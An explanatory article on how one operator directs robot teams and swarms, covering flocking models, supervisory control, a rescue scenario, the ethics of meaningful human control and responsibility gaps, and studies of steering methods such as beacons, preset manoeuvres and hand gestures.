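# Human intent and control when one operator directs many robots or a swarm

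## Terms and the path from an order to robot action

Human-swarm interaction is the branch of robotics that studies how people direct large groups of robots. Usually one person, the operator, gives an order to the whole group, and software works out what each machine should do. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, lists sea exploration, search and rescue, space missions and defence as applications, and reports that one person has supervised a group of 174 ground and air vehicles.

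One operator cannot steer 174 vehicles by hand, so an order to a group of that size passes through several layers of software before any robot moves. Each layer fills in details that the operator did not specify.

### Teams, swarms and fleets

A multi-robot team consists of several robots on a shared mission, each of which can have its own task. In *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, the first survey of the field, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) describe such systems as having explicit goals and plans, and robots with different abilities and roles. In a rescue scenario from *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), for example, a flying robot looks for victims from above and guides ground robots, which approach the victims and enter places the flying robot cannot reach. A person can check the team's plan to see what a particular robot is doing.

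A swarm is a large group of robots whose joint behaviour arises mostly from local rules and exchanges between neighbours, so there may be nothing to look up that links an order to a robot's action. Each robot reacts to its own state and to what it senses nearby. Kolling and colleagues note that one member probably could not do anything useful alone, but that the group keeps working when members fail and can grow very large, because the coordination is simple and decentralised.

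A fleet of independent vehicles has no shared mission. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes 3,000 driverless taxis with about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants answer requests from cars whose software needs information, but they do not watch the cars, and the software can use or reject their answers. This ratio is a poor guide to how many robots one person can direct in a swarm. Each taxi makes a separate trip, so an assistant can deal with one and ignore the rest, while a change to one part of a swarm spreads to its neighbours.

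Researchers still disagree about what counts as a swarm. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, compare a flock of starlings with a light show in which 400 drones form the shape of a bird. Engineers tend to call the light show a swarm, while biologists tend to object. Vega and Nowzari propose a checklist in which the members of a swarm are similar, sense and act for themselves, interact locally and produce a recognisable group behaviour, with no leader and no outside control. The starlings meet these conditions, but the drones do not. Read strictly, the condition against outside control would also exclude any group that takes orders from an operator. Vega and Nowzari nevertheless want engineers to combine guidance from above with swarming below, and their model is a single sheepdog guiding a whole herd.

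The same robots can also switch between being a team and a swarm during a mission. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose robots that follow a central planner while communication is good and fall back on local rules when it fails, for instance when thick walls block radio contact with some of them.

### Local rules and emergent behaviour

Emergence is the appearance of a property in a group through interactions among its members. Flocking is the standard example, and a single rule can produce it.

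Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated points that move across a square at the same constant speed, each starting in a random direction. At every time step a point takes the average direction of all the points within a distance *r* of it, itself included, plus a random error:

$$\theta(t+1) = \langle \theta(t) \rangle_r + \Delta\theta$$

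Here θ is the point's heading, the angle brackets stand for the average over the neighbourhood, and Δθ is a random number between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise. The average heading is the angle whose tangent is ⟨sin θ⟩/⟨cos θ⟩. For neighbours heading at 350 and 10 degrees, this gives 0 degrees, while averaging the two numbers directly would give 180, the opposite direction.

To measure order, the physicists added up the velocities of all *N* points and divided the length of the sum by the length it would have if every point, at speed *v*, moved the same way:

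$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

A value near 0 means the points have no common direction, and a value near 1 means they all move together. In runs with 300 points, a sparse population with little noise split into groups that moved in different directions. When the points were dense and the noise was small, all of them ended up moving in one direction.

Nobody chose that direction, and the program has no setting for it. To send the flock north, an operator has to change the rule, or something the points respond to, and then wait for the effect to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

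Computer animators had already found it hard to direct a group whose members each follow their own rules. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) animated flocks without scripting every bird's path by giving each simulated bird, or "boid", its own behaviour. Lawlor's university lecture *Boids* summarises the rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, match their average velocity, and move toward their average position. Reynolds remarked that real flocks give a "strong impression of intentional, centralized control" although each bird acts only on what it perceives around it. He complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own" after spending much time trying to make the simulated flocks move as intended.

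### Supervisory control

The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's distinction between manual and supervisory control of a remote robot. Under manual control, the operator continuously controls every movement. Under supervisory control, the robot has some autonomy, and the operator sets goals, monitors the robot and corrects it. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, list Sheridan's five roles for the supervisor, usually performed in this order: plan the work, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the outcome for the next round. They write that the amount of monitoring and intervention required depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. A careless order therefore requires more of the operator's attention later, when the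 operator may have none to spare.

People want one operator to direct many robots partly to save on labour. The Predator, an American military drone, needed a crew of two for one aircraft, and armed forces have wanted to reverse that ratio. Speed and reach also matter, since a large group can sense a wide area at once. As Barca points out, other robots can also take over the work of one that fails. The work is often in places too dangerous for people.

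*Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a system of this kind that is already in use in Ukraine. The operator marks an area on a map, and software computes routes for the whole group and prevents collisions. The drones fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. One assault battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month, but the ministry does not say how much of the gain came from having one operator control several drones and how much came from being able to fly through electronic jamming.

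Chen and colleagues warn that operators who hand work to the machines may rely on the automation too much, lose track of the situation, and lose the skill to do the job themselves when the automation fails. Designers choose how much work to hand over, and engineers describe that choice in levels of autonomy.

Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to keep an operator. A person can notice and make up for weaknesses in the software, may know things that the robots cannot sense, and can tell the robots when the mission's goals change. Barca adds that a person can take responsibility for high-risk decisions. That role makes sense only under what ethicists call meaningful human control, in which the system responds to the reasons of responsible people. Barca lists achieving such control among the significant challenges that remain.

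### One order in six steps

Suppose an earthquake has damaged a school and two other buildings, and a rescue coordinator has thirty robots, some flying and some on wheels. The coordinator says, "Search the three buildings, school first, and stay clear of the ambulance route."

Intent is the result the operator wants, together with its limits and priorities, including those the operator leaves unsaid. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) observes that, beyond stating a goal, an instruction may also fix the sequence of operations or name something the robot must avoid. The coordinator's order does both. It becomes robot action through expression, interpretation, division into tasks and execution by local rules. Display and correction then connect the robots back to the coordinator.

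Expression is the step in which the coordinator turns intent into words, a sketch or a gesture. *Distill* (2026) addresses the hard case where a person gives the full task once, at the start, and has little opportunity to correct it afterwards. It also cites earlier work showing that people tend to phrase commands to robots indirectly. At this step, the coordinator leaves out whatever they take for granted, such as keeping noisy drones away from rescuers who are listening for voices.

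Next, software has to turn the sentence into instructions that robots can run. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) calls the gap between a task in ordinary language and an executable algorithm a fundamental challenge, and expects operators to give orders as loose as "explore this zone and find the missing people". "School first" has at least three readings. The robots could finish the school before starting on the other buildings, or start there but be free to leave before finishing, or send most of their number there. If only twelve robots fit into the school, the first reading leaves eighteen idle. The coordinator's priority can get lost if the software picks one reading without showing that there were others.

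Task allocation determines which robot does which job, such as sending six robots to the ground floor and four to the roof. A limit on the whole mission can be lost at this step. For example, "stay clear of the ambulance route" is not part of any one robot's job, and the shortest way from the school to the next building may cross that route.

Once inside the buildings, the robots follow local rules, such as keeping their distance from one another and moving toward rooms that no neighbour has entered. *CommandSwarm* (2026) attributes the difficulty of operating swarms to the need to translate what the user wants into coordinated behaviour at this low level. Some robots will also lose radio contact, which Zhou and Hunt treat as an expected consequence of such missions, not a malfunction. In their design, a group that loses the link continues its task through local coordination. During execution,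 robots can break any limit that the rules leave out. For example, robots keeping their distance from one another may push one of the group out of the schoolyard and onto the ambulance route.

Then the coordinator has to find out what is happening. Thirty video feeds are too many to watch, so the display condenses them. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) mentions alignment, grouping and coverage as measures that summarise a swarm. Such figures can be correct and still mislead by leaving out the detail that would have changed the coordinator's mind. For example, a display might correctly show that 90 per cent of a school has been covered when the remaining tenth is the basement where the children took shelter. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, stresses that what operators see has already been filtered, fused, scored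 and ranked, and treats the design of the display as a moral choice about what they are able to notice.

After the robots start acting, the operator may need to correct the order. If the ambulances switch to another street halfway through the search, the coordinator must realise that this affects the robots, set a new limit and get it to all thirty. Barca notes that delays on the radio link make it hard for an operator to know a swarm's current state. The operator also has no reliable signal for when to step in. According to *HECTOR* (2026), no universal metric predicts whether a plan will stay sound once execution begins, so people have to judge. A correction can be useless if it reaches the robots after the situation that called for it has changed again.

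### Who settles what the order means

Suppose a drone picks up voices from the second building while the school is half searched. The order puts the school first, probably because children were likely to be inside, but it doesn't settle what the robots should do now. The coordinator might well want some of them to leave for the second building at once, or might know that it is about to collapse and want them to stay out.

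Interpretive control is the operator's power to settle what an order means, especially in cases the operator did not foresee. It differs from the power to stop the robots. A coordinator who can halt all thirty robots still has no interpretive control over "school first" if the software interprets the order itself and never reports the voices next door. Longo describes a similar condition in organisations that turn their oversight rules into dashboard prompts. Operators there may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt, dissent or interpret the situation differently.

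The software can ask the operator for clarification when there are three robots, but larger groups leave little time for each one. An hour divided equally gives each of thirty robots two minutes and each of 174 vehicles about 21 seconds, including the time the operator needs to understand the question. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) cites researchers who see mental load as the main bottleneck when a person conveys intent to dozens of machines at once. Having the operator make every decision would not solve the problem either, because full human control negates the autonomy of the swarm, according to *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025).

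Each added robot thus leaves the operator less attention for each machine and leaves more of the interpretation to software. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working at once, measures only part of the problem, because robots can be busy doing the wrong thing. It is harder to determine how much of the interpretation an operator can leave to software before their control becomes merely nominal.

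## What makes human control meaningful

Meaningful human control of an autonomous system requires more than having a person present. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that works to prevent harm from weapons, called for international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) credits the group with coining the term, which campaigners and some governments then brought into treaty talks.

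In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not substantively control the machine. Article 36's summary of the paper lists four requirements for control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting; timely human action, with the potential to intervene; and accountability to a certain standard.

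The list gives engineers goals, but it does not explain why meeting them amounts to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an explanation in the philosophy of free will, which has long dealt with the link between control and responsibility.

### Guidance control

Their starting point is a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Both are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for an action even if it has a full causal explanation. Compatibilism suits the case of machines because it lets us ask what kind of process led to the action. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape causes, handing any decision to a robot might end it.

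A person has guidance control over an action when the process that produces it meets two requirements. First, the process must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would usually lead to a different action. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street and recognise a good reason to help, but be unable to go outside, so the process fails this requirement. Second, the process must be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made that random process their own and cannot blame the coin for the result.

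Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robotic system as part of the process through which people act. On this view, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition and ownership the tracing condition. A system must meet both for human control to be meaningful.

### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons or facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a system that reports whether children are in a building, it gives two requirements:

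- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report them.

Both cover situations that may never have occurred, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

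The condition requires the robots to track human reasons as well as facts. If the rescue coordinator learns that the ambulances have moved to another street, the robots' behaviour has to change with the coordinator's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking will be imperfect and that people will have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They expect a care robot to respond more readily to a user's distress than a shop robot would.

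### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Moral philosophers use "tracing" for cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

Responsibility for what a complex machine does can trace back to people other than its operator. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from a collision, and pilots normally defer to these systems in an emergency. A pilot who skipped the preflight checks may be responsible for being unable to avoid a crash later. But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, the responsibility may lie with that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have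 a duty to enable users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group has only one kind of understanding, so nobody meets the condition.

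A commander would have a lot to assess before using an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, whose list of what a general would have to consider includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators have been trained.

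Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot operate within the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control over it, and that control makes the commander clearly guilty.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons a system should follow. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can meet it without always following its operator, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others in the chain, such as designers or legislators. For example, a driverless car should obey the traffic rules even if its passenger interprets them differently.

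Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) sort reasons by how close they are to the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to overtake now is a near reason. The plan to get home by six is more distant, and society's interest in safe roads is more distant still. These reasons often belong to different people, and knowing this helps a designer see where conflicts will arise.

Suppose a drone finds a child at a window of the damaged school, and the coordinator wants it to stay there. The drone's designer programmed it to fly home when its battery falls to 20 per cent. The head of the rescue service ordered all drones to leave the area when a helicopter approaches. The coordinator's reason is the nearest, but that alone does not give it priority, because a drone that stays could bring down the helicopter.

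Armed forces have long experience with this problem. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a UNIDIR study based on the literature, interviews and a focus group, cites an Indian military doctrine of centralised intent and decentralised execution. Superiors state what they want and set limits, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. On that model, the helicopter rule binds the coordinator, who otherwise decides where the drone goes. The battery rule is harder to fit into this model because the designer is outside the chain of command and chose the number before anyone knew about the child. A coordinator who can override the battery rule has more interpretive control than one who cannot.

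The design of a system thus affects whose reasons can influence what it does. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, compares two American weapon systems. Commanders using Aegis, a naval system, write a specific doctrine for each mission that limits how it can be used. Operators of Patriot, a ground-based missile system, choose between pre-programmed modes on a display. Verbruggen reports the argument that Aegis captures the commander's intent, whereas Patriot embodies that of its designers and testers. She expects most battlefield swarms to resemble Patriot in this respect, with operators choosing from "playbooks" of prepared tactics. She warns that these playbooks reflect the intentions of designers, not operators, and leave less room to adapt if the situation changes.

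### What a swarm does to tracking

An operator who has a new reason to act differently can change a team's central plan, but no robot in a decentralised swarm holds such a plan. Verbruggen points out that only the individual robots exist physically, so an operator cannot command the swarm as a single entity.

In one account, an operator can influence a swarm in four ways. The operator can switch to another set of algorithms, change a parameter such as the minimum distance between robots, steer selected robots so that others respond to them, or alter the environment. The last method often uses virtual objects, such as a simulated predator that the robots avoid. Most of these methods work indirectly, by changing what individual robots do in the hope of producing the right group behaviour.

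If the ambulances switch streets, the coordinator could place a virtual obstacle along the new route. Each robot might follow its instructions and avoid the obstacle, but the group could split in two, leaving half of the robots cut off from the school. The group's behaviour would then no longer track the coordinator's reasons, so the condition has to be tested on the whole group.

Tracking the facts is also harder, because each robot acts on local information. A robot at the back of the school may detect a gas leak that should change what the robots at the front are doing, but they will carry on as before unless the information reaches them.

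### What a swarm does to tracing

Engineers can check that each robot meets its specification, but Verbruggen explains that this does not validate the behaviour of the group. They usually develop that behaviour by making small changes to the algorithms until the group does what they want. They may therefore know that a setting worked in their trials but not when it will stop working. Most trials also take place in simulations or laboratories, without the noise and changing conditions that cause much of the unpredictability. Errors are hard to reproduce, partly because the number of possible interactions grows quickly as robots are added.

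Ekelhof and Persi Paoli likewise find no general method for explaining how individual rules relate to group behaviour. Some experts they cite consider emergent behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think people can predict simple behaviours, though not the details.

In the flocking model of Vicsek and colleagues, an observer can predict that a dense group with little noise will move together, but not in which direction. That would be enough understanding for some missions, but not if one direction led into an empty field and another into the path of an ambulance. To satisfy the tracing condition, a person therefore has to understand the aspects of group behaviour that could cause harm, but does not have to predict every movement.

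### Control across several functions

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli divide human involvement in a swarm into command, control and coordination. Command is the orders people give, control is the architecture that distributes those orders among the robots, and coordination is how the robots carry them out together, for instance by following a leader, voting or reacting to their neighbours. The operator typically handles only command during a mission, while designers have settled much of the rest beforehand.

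The study compares four architectures, which differ in how an order reaches the robots.

| Architecture | Path of the order | Consequences for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | To one robot, which instructs each of the others | Relatively predictable, but losing that robot can cripple the group unless another takes over |
| Hierarchical | To several "squad leaders", which instruct their squads | Less vulnerable to communication failures, but slower as the group grows |
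| Ensemble-level | To the whole group, whose members work out how to carry it out | No single point of failure, but specific actions are hard to predict |
| Behavioural | To the whole group, as a choice from a library of behaviours | More predictable than ensemble-level control, but weak in situations the library does not cover |

No architecture is best in every respect. Ensemble-level control copes well with jamming and lost robots because it depends little on any one machine or on constant contact with the operator. For the same reasons, the operator is less able to predict or change what individual robots do. A buyer who asks for a swarm that keeps working when communications fail may therefore give up some of what tracking and tracing require.

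Ekelhof and Persi Paoli nevertheless argue that interaction between machines need not remove human control. People can exert some control before launch by limiting where and when a swarm operates. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones worked out their paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to ask for a "box" of airspace instead.

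Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar proposal for driverless cars. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, giving it a separate lane can keep it under meaningful human control. The method works as long as the people who draw the box know what will be inside it. A box around the school would not help if the ambulances were later sent through the schoolyard.

### Responsibility gaps and the moral crumple zone

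When these conditions are not met, it may be impossible to find anyone responsible for the harm a system causes, for example if robots block an ambulance and a patient dies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four such responsibility gaps, which Longo applies to drone swarms in disaster response.

- **Culpability gap:** nobody can legitimately be blamed for the death.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved cannot explain to others why the robots were in the street.
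- **Public accountability gap:** citizens get no explanation from the rescue service or other public bodies.
- **Active responsibility gap:** before the accident, nobody was sufficiently aware, able or motivated to prevent it.

The active responsibility gap concerns the future, so a public inquiry cannot close it after the event. The other gaps can also occur separately. For example, an engineer might reconstruct from the logs exactly why the robots moved into the street and still find nobody to blame.

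When there is a culpability gap, organisations may be tempted to blame whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. In Longo's summary, the person nearest to the system takes the blame for failures that a much wider arrangement produced. The coordinator would be an obvious candidate because they gave the order. The record would also include the fact that they had a stop button, but it might leave out that the display gave them no reason to press it.

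Verbruggen warns that using many connected machines at once may weaken a swarm operator's sense of responsibility. The operator would still be held accountable if something went badly wrong, and she questions whether that is fair to someone who is struggling to control the weapon. Requiring human approval could make this worse. Longo cites research by Green (2022) suggesting that such requirements can encourage "rubber-stamping" and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

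### Making the idea testable

According to Sterz and colleagues (2024), effective human oversight requires a supervisor with causal power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Longo uses these four conditions to show why a nominal supervisor does not close the gaps.

The stop button gives the coordinator some causal power, but not knowledge of where all thirty robots are heading. After a sixteen-hour shift, the coordinator may know what to do but be too exhausted to do it. And if the rescue service rewards coordinators only for speed, they may not want to interrupt a search. An investigator can check each of these conditions separately, which makes them more useful than asking whether there was a human in the loop.

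Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) turn tracking and tracing into four properties of the whole system of people and machines:

- It has an explicit description of the morally sensitive situations in which it may operate.
- The people and the machines have suitable and compatible representations of each other and of the task.
- Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
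- Explicit links connect the machines' actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property provides a test for a moral crumple zone. If the coordinator is responsible for every robot but has no authority to change the rules for how the robots move, the coordinator's responsibility exceeds their authority. The rescue service can fix this by giving the coordinator more authority or assigning part of the responsibility to whoever sets the rules.

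### Is the term too vague?

Critics doubt that a term as contested as "meaningful human control" can guide design. Verbruggen found that scholars use it to mean very different things, including a person's place in the decision loop, a legal mechanism for keeping people responsible, and a design principle. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023) reviewed 55 articles on people working with drone swarms and found very little guidance on how to design these partnerships. They consider meaningful human control a promising foundation, which suggests that most of the work of applying it to swarms had yet to be done.

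Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always presented the term as a way to structure the debate. That is a fair defence of a phrase used by diplomats, but it does not help an engineer decide whether a swarm is ready for use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is more helpful because it rules some systems out. In this mission, a swarm that cannot respond to a change in the ambulance route fails their tracking condition, however many people are watching it.

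Their account still leaves much to decide in each case, including how reliable the response must be. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve a remaining ambiguity so that designers can apply the idea more easily. No definition will end all disagreement, because people can agree that a system should track the relevant moral reasons and still disagree about which reasons those are. The vagueness objection is therefore strongest when the term alone is used as a standard for approval, and much weaker once a designer has named the people, the reasons and the required response for a particular mission.

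### Is control the wrong goal?

Longo argues that ethicists who equate responsibility with control ask too much of people, because nobody in a complex system can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness of the situation. He prefers "response-ability", the capacity to remain perceptive and morally attuned to what is happening. On this view, operators do not need to oversee everything, but they need systems and organisations that support their judgment. For example, an interface might show evidence against its own recommendation, and a log might record the operator's reasons at the time as well as the outcome.

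Longo cites Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as an example of the demanding view, but their account is less demanding than he suggests. They say that control does not require direct or immediate intervention and that several people can contribute to it. Longo later describes meaningful human control over drone swarms as distributed across many people and phases, and says that it does not require a person to direct every drone. The two positions are therefore closer than the contrast between control and response-ability implies.

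His proposal does add that reviews after a mission should distinguish between operators who were overloaded, those who culpably broke a rule, and those who reasonably disagreed with it. This would make it harder to unfairly blame the nearest person for the system's failures, and would show the organisation what to change before the next mission.

But response-ability cannot replace control, because an operator with good judgment still needs a way to affect what the robots do. A coordinator who notices the ambulance, understands the danger and cares about the patient cannot help if no command will clear the street in time.

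### Three questions for any system

To check whether a system's behaviour changes when the responsible person's reasons change, testers can give a group of robots an order, change one of the reasons behind it halfway through, and observe how the whole group responds. They should include changes that the designers did not prepare for, because a system may handle a new destination well but have no way to accept a new priority.

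For human control to be meaningful, one named person should be able to say what the group is likely to do in the setting where it is used, where that prediction stops being reliable, and what they themselves will have to answer for. A system fails this test if only the developers understand its behavior but the operator is held responsible for it.

Human control is meaningful only if the person can act in time. The engineer who best understands a swarm may be asleep in another city when it goes wrong. Even someone at the controls needs time to notice the problem, decide what to do and send a command, and the robots then need time to respond. If an ambulance will arrive in 90 seconds and the robots take three minutes to clear the street, a working stop button does not give the coordinator control over what happens to the patient.

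## Turning gestures and demonstrations into swarm behaviour

The survey by Kolling and colleagues sorts the ways of steering a swarm into four types: switching the algorithm, changing its parameters, altering the environment, and moving chosen leaders.

### Four ways of steering

An operator can change a swarm's behaviour by switching its algorithm or by changing a parameter. In the flocking model of Vicsek and colleagues, for example, each point takes the average heading of its neighbours. The operator switches the algorithm by replacing that rule with another, such as "move toward your neighbours", which makes the flock gather instead of travelling. The operator can also keep the rule and change a number in it, such as the noise η. Reducing η makes the points in a dense but disordered flock head in the same direction.

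The operator can alter the environment if the robots react to something around them. For example, if robots move toward any beacon in range, the operator can place a virtual beacon north of the flock. Robots outside its range carry on as before. The operator can also use leaders by driving one or a few robots by hand. Neighbouring robots include the leaders' headings in their averages, so the turn spreads through the group with a delay.

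The operator can also drive a "predator" that the other robots avoid. *Human-Swarm Interaction*, by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, cites a 2012 study by Goodrich and colleagues in which leaders were better at moving a flock that stayed together, while predators could split it into subgroups.

Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, let the operator push every drone at once and set how strongly the push counts:

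$$\mathbf{d}_i' = \mathbf{d}_i + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction that the local rules give drone *i*, **u**ᵢ is the direction derived from the operator's hand movements, and α is the weight of the operator's input. At α = 0 the operator has no influence. With this method, a supervisor guided 16 simulated drones through a narrow canyon that the swarm could not cross by itself. When α is high, strong operator input can outweigh the rule in **d**ᵢ that keeps drones from getting too close to one another.

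### Selecting robots or placing beacons

In 2013, Kolling and colleagues published the first experiment to compare two of these types of steering. Thirty-two participants, mostly students, directed simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots. Some drew a rectangle around robots on the screen and gave them one of seven behaviours, such as stopping, spreading out or moving to a point. These robots stayed selected wherever they went. The others placed beacons, which stayed in place and gave an assigned behaviour to any robot that came within range.

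After 25 minutes of training, each participant completed seven five-minute missions. Simulated people appeared at random places on a map, each with information worth up to 50 points. Nearby robots collected the points, and the value of each unattended person's information fell by half a point per second. The robots also had to stay linked by radio to a base station. With 100 robots, participants who selected robots averaged 779 points, and those who placed beacons averaged 627.

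Participants using selection gave 56 commands per mission, each affecting about 10 robots. Those using beacons gave 39, each affecting about 30. Beacon users tended to score lower the more robots their commands affected. A beacon can capture passing robots that the operator did not mean to redirect.

Kolling and colleagues also ran the missions without an operator. In the simplest version, each robot moved straight until it hit something and then turned in a random direction, as it would if an operator did nothing. The table shows the percentage of all available information that 100 robots collected.

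| Map | Selection | Beacons | Random motion, no operator | Best autonomous program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49 | 38 | 64 | 75 |
| Two rooms | 38 | 33 | 44 | 53 |
| Cluttered | 36 | 31 | 34 | 60 |
| Corridors and rooms | 35 | 30 | 29 | 42 |
| Clutter and corridors, layout unknown | 37 | 34 | 35 | 61 |

On the open map, participants would have done better if they had not intervened. On the last three maps, their results did not differ significantly from those of random motion. However, participants adapted better to obstacles than the simple programs, whose scores fell steeply between the open map and the corridors.

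The best programs had an advantage because Kolling and colleagues wrote them for this task and made the robots approach anyone they sensed. Participants had no single command for this simple intent. To get the same effect with beacons, an operator would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes, three for each of the 75 people who appeared on average.

Larger swarms were harder for people to direct. Kolling and colleagues gave the robots in larger swarms weaker sensors, so that every swarm had about the same overall capability, and the autonomous programs scored about the same at every size. But participants' scores fell by about 81 points for each additional 100 robots when they used selection, and by about 147 when they used beacons. Participants did not give more commands to larger swarms, so each command affected more robots and control became less precise.

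An operator may also fail because they cannot see enough. Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*, asked people to gather 25 simulated robots into one cluster in an arena divided by walls. An operator could drive one robot at a time and switch the algorithm of that robot and its connected neighbours. Untrained participants who saw the whole arena gathered 90 per cent of the robots. Those who had the same controls but saw only one robot's sensor readings did no better than a program that issued random commands. Three members of the development team, with several hours of practice, gathered 85 per cent without seeing the whole arena.

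### Preset manoeuvres

More recent work gives operators commands that are closer to what they want to achieve. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, November 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 24 participants herded 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals followed flocking rules like those of Reynolds and moved away from a helper robot, which acted as a sheepdog. Participants either steered the helper with a joystick or pressed buttons for preset manoeuvres (circle left, circle right, drive and stop).

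For "drive", the software draws the smallest convex outline around the flock, finds its centre **C** and its largest radius *R*, and sends the helper to the point

$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{C} - (R+d)\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

where **û** is the direction from the flock to the pen and *d* is a safety distance. This puts the helper behind the flock, and the software recalculates the point as the flock moves.

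In 90 seconds, participants penned an average of 20 animals with the manoeuvres and 10 with the joystick. They also rated the workload lower with the manoeuvres, at 9.7 compared with 11.9 on a 21-point scale. Ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two methods, for example to deal with a flock that had split.

Part of the gain came from building the goal into the command. The formula for "drive" includes the pen's location, while participants using the joystick had to work out the approach themselves. The same button would hinder an operator who wanted the flock somewhere else. The software also ignored groups of fewer than three animals when it calculated the centre. This keeps a single stray from misdirecting the helper, but an operator who wants every animal in the pen has to notice the stray and fetch it.

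### From a hand to a group command

Gestures suit an operator who stands near the robots and has no console. To turn a gesture into group behaviour, the robots have to sense the hand, recognise the gesture, work out which robots it is meant for and carry out the matching command.

*Distributed Consensus for Interaction between Humans and Mobile Robot Swarms* (Giusti, Nagi and colleagues, 2012) describes a system in which the operator wears an orange glove. A robot finds the glove in its camera image by colour, and its software computes 20 measurements of the shape of the glove's outline. A classifier then uses these measurements to assign a probability to each known gesture. The classifier was trained on 70,000 images that 13 robots took from 65 viewpoints.

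A robot that sees the hand from the side may mistake two fingers for one, so the robots move to get better views and share their estimates through infrared messages, which they pass on from neighbour to neighbour. Each robot adds up all the estimates it has made or received. Its confidence is the gap between the totals for the two leading gestures:

$$\lambda = D_{i'} - D_{i''}$$

Suppose three robots give "two fingers" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and "one finger" 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 1.9 and 0.8, so the lead, λ, is 1.1. If the threshold is 1, a robot with all three estimates decides on "two fingers" and broadcasts its decision, which the others adopt. Alone, the first robot, which has a poor view, would have had a lead of only 0.1 and would have kept looking. If robots reach conflicting decisions, they adopt the decision with the highest confidence. In the demonstration,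 the robots responded to "two" by splitting into two groups that moved in opposite directions.

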